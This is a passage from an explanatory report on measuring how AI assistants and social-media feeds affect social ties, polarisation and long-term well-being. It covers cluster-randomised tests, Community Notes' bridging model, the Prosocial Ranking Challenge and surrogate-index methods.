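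The best-known use of this approach is a 1997 study of Chicago by Sampson, Raudenbush and Felton Earls. Its published reliabilities match those last two figures. In 1995, interviewers surveyed 8,782 residents of 343 neighbourhoods. They asked how likely neighbours would be to do something if, say, children were skipping school or spraying graffiti, or the local fire station faced cuts. They also asked whether people in the neighbourhood trusted and helped one another. Neighbourhoods that scored high on one set of questions usually scored high on the other, so the researchers combined the two into a single measure, collective efficacy.

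Neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy had less violence, even after the researchers controlled for poverty, resident turnover and the characteristics of survey respondents. An increase of two standard deviations in collective efficacy was associated with a homicide rate about 40% lower. But violence can also make people less willing to step in, and the link weakened, though it didn't disappear, when the researchers controlled for earlier homicides. We therefore can't tell from this study how much of the difference collective efficacy caused.

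Raudenbush and Sampson also took measurements that didn't rely on surveys. Observers drove through 80 of the neighbourhoods with video cameras and recorded litter, graffiti and what people were doing on more than 23,000 stretches of street. A company could similarly count how many colleagues answer questions in an office's shared channels, although people might ask fewer questions there if they knew about the count.

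### Why randomising single users misses part of the effect

Anderson and colleagues observe that nearly every process for optimising an AI product relies on per-user measures and leaves effects on the wider population to later audits. They want a well-being mode to include constraints on harm to other people. It would be hard to check whether these constraints worked with an ordinary A/B test, because the test compares two groups of users and the harm may reach both.

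In a hypothetical office, each worker asks colleagues for help five times a week and receives five requests. A new AI assistant answers two of each user's five questions.

| | Requests made | Requests received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the assistant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Half have it: users | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Half have it: other workers | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Everybody has it | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the company gives the assistant to a random half of its workers, they have two fewer exchanges a week than the other half. If it gives the assistant to everyone, each worker loses four. The test misses half of the loss because every request involves two people, and some of the colleagues who hear from users less often are in the control group. Testing more people in the same way wouldn't help.

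A company could measure how an AI assistant affects exchanges between workers by randomising whole offices. It could give the assistant to everyone in some offices, to nobody in others, and to half the workers in a third set. If workers have 6 exchanges where everyone has the assistant and 10 where nobody does, the full effect is a loss of 4 exchanges per worker. If workers without the assistant in the third set have 9, the loss of 1 exchange compared with offices where nobody has it is the effect on people who don't use the product.

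In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and co-authors varied the share of young French jobseekers who were offered help finding work, from none to all, across 235 local labour markets. Those offered help were more likely to find a stable job than others nearby. But this was partly because they took jobs the others would have got, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit. Comparing individuals only within each labour market would have made it look far more successful.

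Randomising whole offices requires many more people than randomising individuals, because colleagues resemble each other. If each office has 50 people and differences between offices account for 5% of the variation in trust, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in the share of people who trust others would then take about 135,000 users in each arm instead of 39,000, spread over about 2,700 offices. The groups also have to contain most of the relevant social ties. Randomising offices wouldn't capture an effect on a user's sister if she worked somewhere else.

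### An app that its users would pay to switch off

Tests on individuals sometimes get even the direction of an effect wrong. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram. The students had real money at stake, because the researchers might act on their choices.

Active users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The amounts fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers told them to assume that all the other participants at their university had been offered money to leave too. Finally, the researchers asked about switching off the accounts of every participating student, including the user's own. The average user was willing to pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Sixty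 per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

These answers are consistent if not using an app becomes unpleasant when everyone else does. A user's loss from leaving alone is the value of using the app minus the value of being left out of it, so the TikTok figures imply the following averages:

| Situation | Value to a user, compared with no TikTok on campus |
|---|---|
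| Nobody uses it | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$24 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$79 |

Each user would have been $24 better off if TikTok had vanished from campus altogether. A test that blocked the app only for random individuals would not show this. Each of them would lose $55, so researchers might conclude that the app was good for them.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that including people who didn't use the apps raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wanted their app switched off, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. By contrast, the students put a clearly positive value on the existence of navigation apps, which people can use without caring who else does.

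The results are stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, but both have limits. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students are unusually exposed to what their peers do. The question also concerned a four-week break, and people might enjoy a month off together without wanting an app to disappear. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users.

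Similar pressure may apply to AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, asked about 2,000 parents what they would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to an AI platform. Parents would pay over 60% more if they believed that 80% of other teenagers used AI than if they believed that 20% did. Information about possible harm to skills made parents more worried and more supportive of restrictions at school, but hardly changed what they would pay. A company that looked only at sales would see healthy demand, though many of these parents might prefer a restriction that applied to every child.

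### From fewer questions to thinner ties

An assistant can serve each of its users well and still reduce the small requests people make of one another, which are how they get to know each other and form mutual obligations. The evidence for this is strongest at the first step, when someone decides whom to ask.

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, had 248 knowledge workers read short scenarios in which they did a task with or without AI, then rate on a five-point scale whether they would ask a particular colleague for help. Ratings were 0.24 points lower with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), while the drop for looking up information (0.12) could be due to chance. Because the first scenario never involved AI, a slight downward drift in people's answers over the course of the study may have added to the gap, but the drift was too small to explain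 much of it.

People may not do what they predict after reading a scenario. But in-person contact also rose in the trial that took AI away from ChatGPT users, which makes it more plausible that AI had been displacing some of that contact. The trial randomised people individually, so most of the participants' friends presumably kept their assistants and had no new reason to ask the participants for anything. Contact might have risen further if whole families or offices had stopped using AI together.

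It is less clear that fewer requests weaken relationships. Chow and colleagues cite research that links asking for help with trust and supportive colleagues, but people also ask more readily when they already trust each other. Some requests are a nuisance, and several participants said they didn't want to bother colleagues with questions they could answer themselves. Chow and colleagues also cite a study in which workers who used AI often were lonelier but helped their colleagues more, because AI use increased their need for company.

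A decline in asking for help might then reinforce itself. Chow and colleagues mention a finding that people's willingness to seek help depends more on what is normal in their workplace than on the task or their own personality. If that is right, a worker who never uses AI might stop asking for help because everyone around her has stopped. Denton and colleagues argue more broadly that a taste for one-sided, frictionless conversation could spread and weaken norms of reciprocity, but they draw this argument from existing literature and did not test it.

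If AI leads people to make fewer requests of each other, their town or office may become worse at acting together, but this is still a guess. The Chicago study suggests that fewer requests would matter, but it predates these products by decades and did not follow neighbourhoods as their ties declined.

The step with the strongest evidence is also the easiest to change. In the scenarios with AI, people were 0.31 points more willing to ask a colleague when they had used the assistant in a workspace colleagues could see. Some said their colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had tried. But a shared workspace also lets managers watch, and some workers might respond by asking the assistant less, too.

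### Whether anything is lost beyond individual lives

Many economists and philosophers would object that a town can't suffer, and that cohesion matters only for its effects on the people who live there. If Birch's residents are as satisfied, healthy and safe as Alder's, and stay that way, it is hard to say what is wrong with Birch. On this view, a measure of the group would add nothing to a complete record of how every person's life goes.

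Someone who accepts all of that may still want to measure ties, because no survey provides a complete record. Much of the value of a tie, like that of insurance, appears only in an emergency. In July 1995 a heat wave killed some 700 people in Chicago. Eric Klinenberg's *Heat Wave* (2002) compares two adjoining neighbourhoods with similar numbers of old people living alone. About 40 people per 100,000 died in North Lawndale, and about 4 in South Lawndale, where busy streets and shops drew old people out of their homes and into contact with others. A comparison of two neighbourhoods can't separate the effect of ties from that of shops or crime. But if such an emergency comes once in fifty years, surveys of life satisfaction in the other 49 may not reveal that one neighbourhood is far more exposed.

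Individual measures may also miss a loss that everyone shares. If people throughout a country gradually ask less of each other, a test that compares two groups of users won't show the change, because both groups are equally affected. Satisfaction might never fall if people got used to having fewer friends to call on. If it did fall, the clubs and habits that would have rebuilt those ties might already be gone.

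The objection still limits what a company should conclude from a count of ties. A fall in requests between colleagues could mean that people are drifting apart, or that they are enjoying fewer interruptions. A company that randomised whole offices could find out which by recording who helped whom across teams, then checking whether people in offices with fewer exchanges later found it harder to get help when they needed it.

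## Reduced hostility between groups as a stand-in for cohesion

Recording who helps whom takes months, and few companies have the data. Asking people how they feel about the opposing political side is much quicker. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often use it to judge whether a change to a social media feed has improved relations between groups.

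### Thermometers and friendships

Researchers usually measure hostility between groups with a feeling thermometer. In Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month test of altered feeds, Americans rated each party's voters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who supported neither party said which one they felt closer to. Someone who rates her own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in that study.

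Social-distance questions measure how close a relationship people would accept. In an older version, researchers ask parents how they would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party. Stray and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were having friends from each party. They converted the thermometer gap and the friendship gap to a common scale and averaged them into one index.

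These questions take seconds to answer, and the answers can change within days of a change in what people read. They also name the group that people are meant to think of, unlike the general question about trust. American surveys have used the feeling thermometer for decades, so researchers can compare an effect with the long-term trend.

The gap can also shrink without anyone becoming friendlier to the other side. If the woman who answered 75 and 35 warms to the other side by 10 degrees, her gap falls to 30, but it also falls to 30 if she cools towards her own side by 10 degrees. Researchers should therefore report the two temperatures separately.

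Some coldness is also reasonable. A Muslim resident may give 5 degrees to a party that wants to close her mosque. If a feed raised her rating to 20 while the party kept its policy, it would be hard to call the town more cohesive.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

A feeling thermometer rating describes a person, so a platform can't use it to rank individual posts. Bridging-based ranking instead scores each item, favouring those that appeal to people who usually disagree. The largest working example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

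Twitter at first displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which meant that a large enough faction could get its own notes published. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which Twitter's staff designed. It models each rating as a sum:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how lenient this rater is, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is the quality of the note. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, which is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on which party anyone supports, by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings.

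Whether a note appears depends only on its quality score, which had to be at least 0.40 at launch. The fitting procedure penalises large quality scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so it attributes as much approval as possible to shared viewpoints. A note therefore gets a high quality score only if people with different viewpoints found it helpful.

In this invented example, *μ* is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1.

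| Note | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a senator's false claim | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Links to the senator's voting record | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the mocking note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the −1 side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the rater on the other. For the second note, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone. The old rule would have displayed only the mocking note, and the new one displays only the link to the voting record. (The penalties would lower both quality scores slightly, without changing the outcome.)

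Wojcik and colleagues tested the new method by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. Notes selected by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes selected by the old rule. Republicans in particular found the new selection more helpful. These are good results for correcting misinformation, but the researchers did not measure whether readers felt warmer towards their opponents.

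### What bridging can miss

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, looked for changes among the volunteers by comparing ratings from the months before and after the switch in February 2022. A score for how neatly the volunteers split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

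The volunteers had thus become less divided into camps but more negative towards one another. The rise in negativity may be a result of how new volunteers qualify to write notes. They must first build up a record of ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a note is quicker than checking its sources. The title also claims more than a before-and-after comparison can establish, since the volunteer population was growing and Twitter was changing in other ways. Still, a platform that tracked only one of the two measures would have concluded that relations had improved or worsened depending on which it chose.

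A bridging system also has to identify the right divide. Community Notes places each volunteer on a single line that roughly corresponds to political left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely independent line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people by politics, they found that X had published 71.5% of those close to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

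Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and adding the second line did not raise their quality scores. But the one-line model records such a note as mildly unpopular with everyone, even though people at one end of the second line support it. The model therefore can't distinguish a disagreement it was not built to represent from mild, general disapproval.

This matters more if a platform uses bridging to rank a whole feed. A post that insults immigrants might please many Republicans and many Democrats, and so score well on a measure of left–right bridging. Immigrants would have reason to object to a feed that brought other people together by promoting such posts.

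### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether such feeds reduce hostility. A browser extension intercepted the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 participants and sent the posts to the researchers' server. The server returned the feeds of a randomly chosen group unchanged and applied one of five ranking methods to each of the other feeds. Three of the methods had won a competition among research teams.

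The table gives each method's effect in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in the third column and worse experiences in the fourth. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | What it did to the feed | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
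| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
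| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Diverse Approval is the closest method to Community Notes, but it used a language model's guess at what average Republicans and Democrats would value, while Community Notes uses real ratings. It had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. The two methods with "bridging" in their names looked for a constructive tone, whether or not both sides approved of the post. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the differences between methods could be due to chance, so the table is a poor guide to which one a platform should choose.

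Across all five methods, the thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The margin of error was also about 1.5 degrees, so the drop narrowly misses the usual standard of significance, which the combined index meets. Participants seem to have warmed slightly to the other party and cooled about as much towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself. If those estimates are right, only about half of the drop in the gap came from greater warmth towards opponents.

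Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees undoes two and a half years of growth. By the same numbers, it undoes about 6% of the whole rise. Substantial changes to the feeds produced this fall. The two methods that only reordered content moved a post in a list of 50 by about 15 places on average.

Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, an increase of about a tenth. Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. These results give little support to the assumption that a company would lose a lot of use by making its feed less hostile.

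The fourth column combines questions about whether people had recently experienced a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The overall decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, and both methods inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow. The Challenge team also says it had no real chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first.

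Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. They do report that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. However, their published questionnaire puts "most people can be trusted" at 0 and "you can't be too careful" at 100, and they don't mention reversing the answers. Until they clarify this, the result is weak evidence of greater trust.

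The experiment lasted six months, but the final survey took place in January 2025, three to four months after the new rankings began. That is still much longer than most tests of this kind. The Challenge team expects a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because the experiment did not change rankings on phones and gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Some of the team's members are building feeds for Bluesky users that may test this.

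Unlike OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, the design also uses different signals for optimisation and evaluation. The server ranked posts by features of their text or source, and the researchers judged the result by asking people how they felt about their opponents. A post can score well for compassion without changing anyone's feelings, and the thermometer ratings can help the researchers notice when this happens.

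### Why other experiments found nothing

Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors (2025) used the same browser technique on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. After ten days, people who saw less of this material had become warmer towards the other party and people who saw more had become colder, by about 2 degrees. In this experiment, people with the less hostile feed did spend slightly less time on X and give fewer likes.

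Meta's experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election found no effect on polarisation. The researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts on Facebook, or reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Gauthier and co-authors (2026) later switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues summarise that study's results as mixed for engagement and political opinions, with no change in affective polarisation.

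The Challenge team's explanation is that these experiments changed the order or source of posts without selecting for less hostile or more bridging content. This is plausible, since posts from the other side can be just as insulting as posts from one's own. But it doesn't fully explain the result on X. The 2023 audit of Twitter found the latest posts less angry than the ranked ones, so one might have expected a chronological feed to help at least a little.

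Small effects may explain some of the disagreement. An experiment conflicts with the Challenge only if it was precise enough to rule out a change of 0.03 standard deviations, and many were not. The positive results come from two groups of researchers using similar extensions on American volunteers in the same election year. These results are reasonable evidence that feeds can affect hostility, but they provide little evidence about other countries or calmer political periods.

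### Liking opponents and respecting the rules

Partisan hostility is worrying mainly because people who hate the other party may excuse their own side for ignoring a court or refusing to accept an election result. If hostility causes such attitudes, reducing it should weaken them.

In *Interventions Reducing Affective Polarization Do Not Necessarily Improve Anti-democratic Attitudes* (2023), Jan Voelkel and co-authors gave Americans one of three treatments already known to reduce polarisation, such as correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters or prompting people to think about a friend on the other side. The treatments made people like their opponents more, but there was no compelling evidence that they reduced support for undemocratic candidates or for partisan violence.

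These treatments were brief, and a lasting change in feeling might eventually affect what people will tolerate. The Challenge partly tests this because it lasted months. Support for violence rose by an estimated 0.020 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.015 to 0.055), which could easily be chance. But the interval makes it unlikely that support for violence fell by as much as polarisation did. If most participants already rejected violence completely, there may have been little room for a fall.

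People may also support breaking democratic rules for reasons that have little to do with dislike. Someone who expects the other party to cheat may want her own party to cheat first, and warmer feelings toward the other side would not remove that fear. The Challenge measured something close to this fear by asking people how far they thought their opponents would justify violence. The new feeds had no detectable effect on the answers.

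Stray and colleagues cite research on both sides of this dispute, including studies that link affective polarisation to weaker support for democratic norms. A population-wide link is compatible with Voelkel's results, because politicians who attack the courts may also be teaching their supporters to hate the other party. In that case, hostility would be a useful warning sign, but reducing it directly would leave the cause in place. A platform that wants to protect democratic norms should ask about support for those norms as well as about hostility.

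### Respect without contact

Better opinions of opponents may not lead to contact with them either. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026), 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. An AI interviewer had already recorded conversations with some of them about their lives and views. A random half of the participants could explore a chart of the interviewees, arranged by an AI model's estimate of how likely they were to support each proposal, and listen to clips from their interviews. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

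People who had used the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations. They also scored higher on most measures of cohesion, such as seeing the other participants as rational and deserving of respect. But they were not clearly more curious about the other participants or more willing to interact with them. One participant said afterwards that hearing a stranger's story had created no connection, and another feared that a conversation would end badly.

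The experiment was small. People answered the questions soon after using the chart, so the effects may have faded quickly. The results still fit the distinction that definitions of cohesion make between attitudes and behaviour.

The chart increased people's trust in votes that were not real. To make sure that everyone lost, the researchers fixed each outcome in advance and chose which profiles to show so that the average support matched it. This was a sensible way to study how people take defeat, but a dishonest government could use a similar chart to build trust in a fake vote.

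### When polarisation moves and well-being does not

The Challenge reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and changed well-being by −0.003. The confidence interval for well-being runs from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.03, so well-being could have improved by as much as polarisation fell. The results therefore don't show that the new feeds affected polarisation but not well-being.

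The well-being questions asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm or active, woken up rested, or found their days interesting. A real difference would not be surprising, because opinions of the other party's voters probably have little to do with how well most people sleep. A company that tested these feeds only with a well-being survey would see no reason to launch them. If it used only feeling thermometers, it would miss the decline in people's experiences on the platforms.

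The benefit may also go to someone outside the experiment. If a Democrat who sees a calmer feed stops sneering at her Republican brother-in-law, he may enjoy family dinners more, while her own mood may not change.

Nobody has shown that such gains occurred. A defender of the new feeds could also argue that the benefits of lower hostility might appear only after a disputed election, but that argument would be stronger if support for violence had fallen too. On present evidence, a platform that adopted Add News would give its users a slightly worse time in the hope of benefiting the people they disagree with, and it should tell its users this.

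## Delay and noise: learning from outcomes that come late and vary widely

If the benefits of calmer feeds appear only at the next disputed election, a company may wait years to learn whether they work. Friendships and life satisfaction also change slowly, and an early gain can fade as people get used to it. The company has to decide which version of its product to run before these results arrive.

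### One answer for 6,000 videos

Someone who watches 200 short videos a day watches about 6,000 a month. If she rates her life once a month, a recommender learning from her ratings would have to work out which of its roughly 6,000 choices affected each rating, which is an extreme form of the credit-assignment problem.

The simplest way to train on her answer is to give every video she watched that month the same credit. If her rating rises from 6 to 8 because she found a job, the system becomes slightly more likely to show people whatever she watched that month. Over enough users these errors cancel out, because finding a job has little to do with which videos the system picked. But if a month of better videos raises a rating by 0.02 points, and each video contributes equally, one video adds about 0.000003 points, while the random error in a single answer is about 1.3 points.

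Sometimes no single choice causes the harm. Anderson and colleagues describe families who watched a relative come to rely on a chatbot over weeks, lose sleep and withdraw from other people, rarely because of one catastrophic reply. Each reply might look harmless on its own, so a training method that searches for the harmful one might miss the problem, as might a test that consists of a single conversation.

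A company can avoid having to trace late outcomes to individual videos or replies by running an A/B test that compares ratings for two versions of its product a year later. But the test shows only which version did better, and by then the company may have replaced both.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A surrogate is an early outcome used to predict a later one. Cancer researchers use one when they judge a drug by tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction.

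Their method needs two sets of data. Older records contain people's early and late outcomes, but needn't show who received which treatment. The new experiment shows who received which treatment and how they did early on, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The researchers then take three steps:

1. They use the older records to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one.
2. They apply that prediction to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted late outcome is their surrogate index.
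3. They compare the average index in the two groups, and take the difference as the effect on the late outcome.

Let *Y* be the late outcome, *S* the early outcomes, and *X* what researchers knew about a person beforehand, such as age. *P* records whether the person is in the old or the new data. The index is the average late outcome among people in the old data with the same *S* and *X*:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x,\ P = \text{old}\,]$$

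Suppose an older survey shows that each extra evening a week with friends goes with life satisfaction 0.3 points higher a year later, and each extra hour of sleep a night with 0.2 points more. In a month-long test, a new assistant gives its users 0.10 more evenings with friends and costs them 0.05 hours of sleep. The predicted effect after a year is

$$0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times (-0.05) = 0.02 \text{ points}$$

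This is right only under three assumptions. Below, *W* is the version a person receives, *Y*(1) and *S*(1) are the outcomes they would have with the new version, and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) are the outcomes with the old one. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

1. Unconfoundedness: in the experiment, the version people get is unrelated to how they would fare with either version. Random assignment guarantees this.

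$$W \perp \big(Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)\big) \mid X,\ P = \text{new}$$

2. Surrogacy: among people with the same early outcomes and background, those who got the new version do no better or worse later than those who got the old one.

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X,\ P = \text{new}$$

3. Comparability: the early outcomes predict the late one equally well, and in the same way, in both sets of data.

$$P \perp Y \mid S, X$$

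An AI product can easily violate surrogacy. If the assistant also weakens its users' writing, and some of them later miss a promotion because of it, measures of their evenings and sleep won't reflect that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurement, so records from the first month can't include an assistant's effects on its users in the eleventh.

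The two data sets can't reveal such a failure, because nobody in them has both a known version and a known late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test the assumptions with these data. They also show that without the surrogacy assumption, the data would be consistent with an effect of any size if the late outcome could take any value.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose late outcome they already knew. In the late 1980s, a Californian programme called GAIN offered a random selection of welfare recipients help finding work. Researchers then followed everyone's employment for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points.

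Athey and colleagues set Riverside's later results aside and tried to estimate that figure from the first few quarters. Their older records covered 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table compares the surrogate index with simple extrapolation, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of data used | Simple extrapolation (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
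|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After a year and a half, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect. Extrapolation gave almost double that effect because the programme's early benefit faded.

In the first row, however, the index after one quarter gave 1.1 points with a margin of error of only about 0.6, and it was badly wrong. The margin covers only chance variation, not a failure of the assumptions. Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they already had the long-term result. They suggest building a public library of early outcomes that have matched late ones in past experiments, so that others can tell how long to wait.

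With the full data, the researchers could also test the assumptions. By six quarters they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability failed because people in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when two groups there are compared.

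This was also a fairly easy test, because the average over 36 quarters includes the first six. A company that predicts life satisfaction from sleep and evenings with friends has observed none of the outcome it cares about. It can at least use many early outcomes instead of one or two. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the GAIN data and finds that estimates were more accurate when they used earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

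### When the early outcome improves and the late one worsens

A surrogate can even give the wrong direction for an effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug that won approval because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the early outcome, and the early and late outcomes are strongly and positively correlated, yet the treatment worsens the late outcome.

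A short-term surrogate can mislead when an intervention has a harmful side effect that bypasses it, or when a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the long-term outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of free time, which makes people watch more of a streaming service now and more likely to keep subscribing. Heavy viewing therefore predicts that people will stay subscribed, even if getting a busy person to watch more would do little to keep them.

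The paradox can also arise when the early gain and the late loss fall on different people. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen to a streaming service. In an invented example that applies the same pattern to an assistant, a new version is chattier. Users with close friends find it fun, but lonely users stay up late talking to it and see even less of other people.

| | Share of users | Mood after a month, old → new version | Life satisfaction after a year, old → new version |
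|---|---|---|---|
| Users with close friends | 80% | 7.0 → 7.5 | 7.5 → 7.5 |
| Lonely users | 20% | 5.0 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.60 → 6.92 | 7.00 → 6.90 |

With the old version, users with close friends score 2 points higher on mood and 2.5 points higher on later satisfaction than other users. A prediction based on that comparison adds 1.25 points of satisfaction for each point of mood. Average mood rises by 0.32, so the company expects satisfaction to rise by 0.40, but it falls by 0.10.

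Users with friends gained half a point of mood, but their satisfaction a year later was unchanged. Lonely users lost on both measures, so neither group felt better at first and worse later. If the company had recorded who was lonely at the start, and the older data showed the same pattern within each group, it could have made separate predictions. For users with friends, the rise in mood would predict no change in satisfaction. For lonely users, a fall of 0.4 in mood would predict a fall of 0.5 in satisfaction. Together, these predictions give the correct average change in satisfaction of −0.10. But the company would have needed to suspect beforehand that loneliness mattered.

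### What platforms see when they wait

Sigerson and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought such reversals were rare in practice. Netflix reviewed 200 of its A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The experts also said it is often hard for a complicated index to predict a long-term outcome better than the short-term version of the same measure does, such as this week's use as a predictor of use in six months.

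Extrapolation in the GAIN data also got the direction of the effect right, but it got the size wrong by a factor of almost two. That may be accurate enough for deciding whether to launch something, but not for estimating how many WELLBYs it is worth.

Reversals were more common when platforms changed the quality of what people saw. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a control group. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it began sending only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A company concerned about well-being would want to make this kind of change, so it should expect more reversals than the experts' overall impression suggests.

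Even without a reversal, an early reading can be far too small. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size at a steadily slowing rate, the share visible after *t* months is

$$1 - 2^{-t}$$

A test would then show about 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

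The experts admitted that systematic evidence on these questions is scarce. Platforms usually stop tests that go very badly, so the tests that run for months are not a fair sample. All of these results also concern use or revenue. Visits this week and visits next quarter are the same behaviour at two dates, but a person's mood after a chat and their satisfaction with life a year later are different things, so the rarity of reversals in the first case is weak evidence about the second. Bakhshi and colleagues used their survey question to predict a visit the next day, which does not help much either.

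Participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than ordinary records, because random assignment removes the influence of hidden factors such as free time. A 21-month experiment by the music service Pandora on the number of advertisements supports this preference. Researchers checked whether various methods based on ordinary records could reproduce the experiment's result, and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

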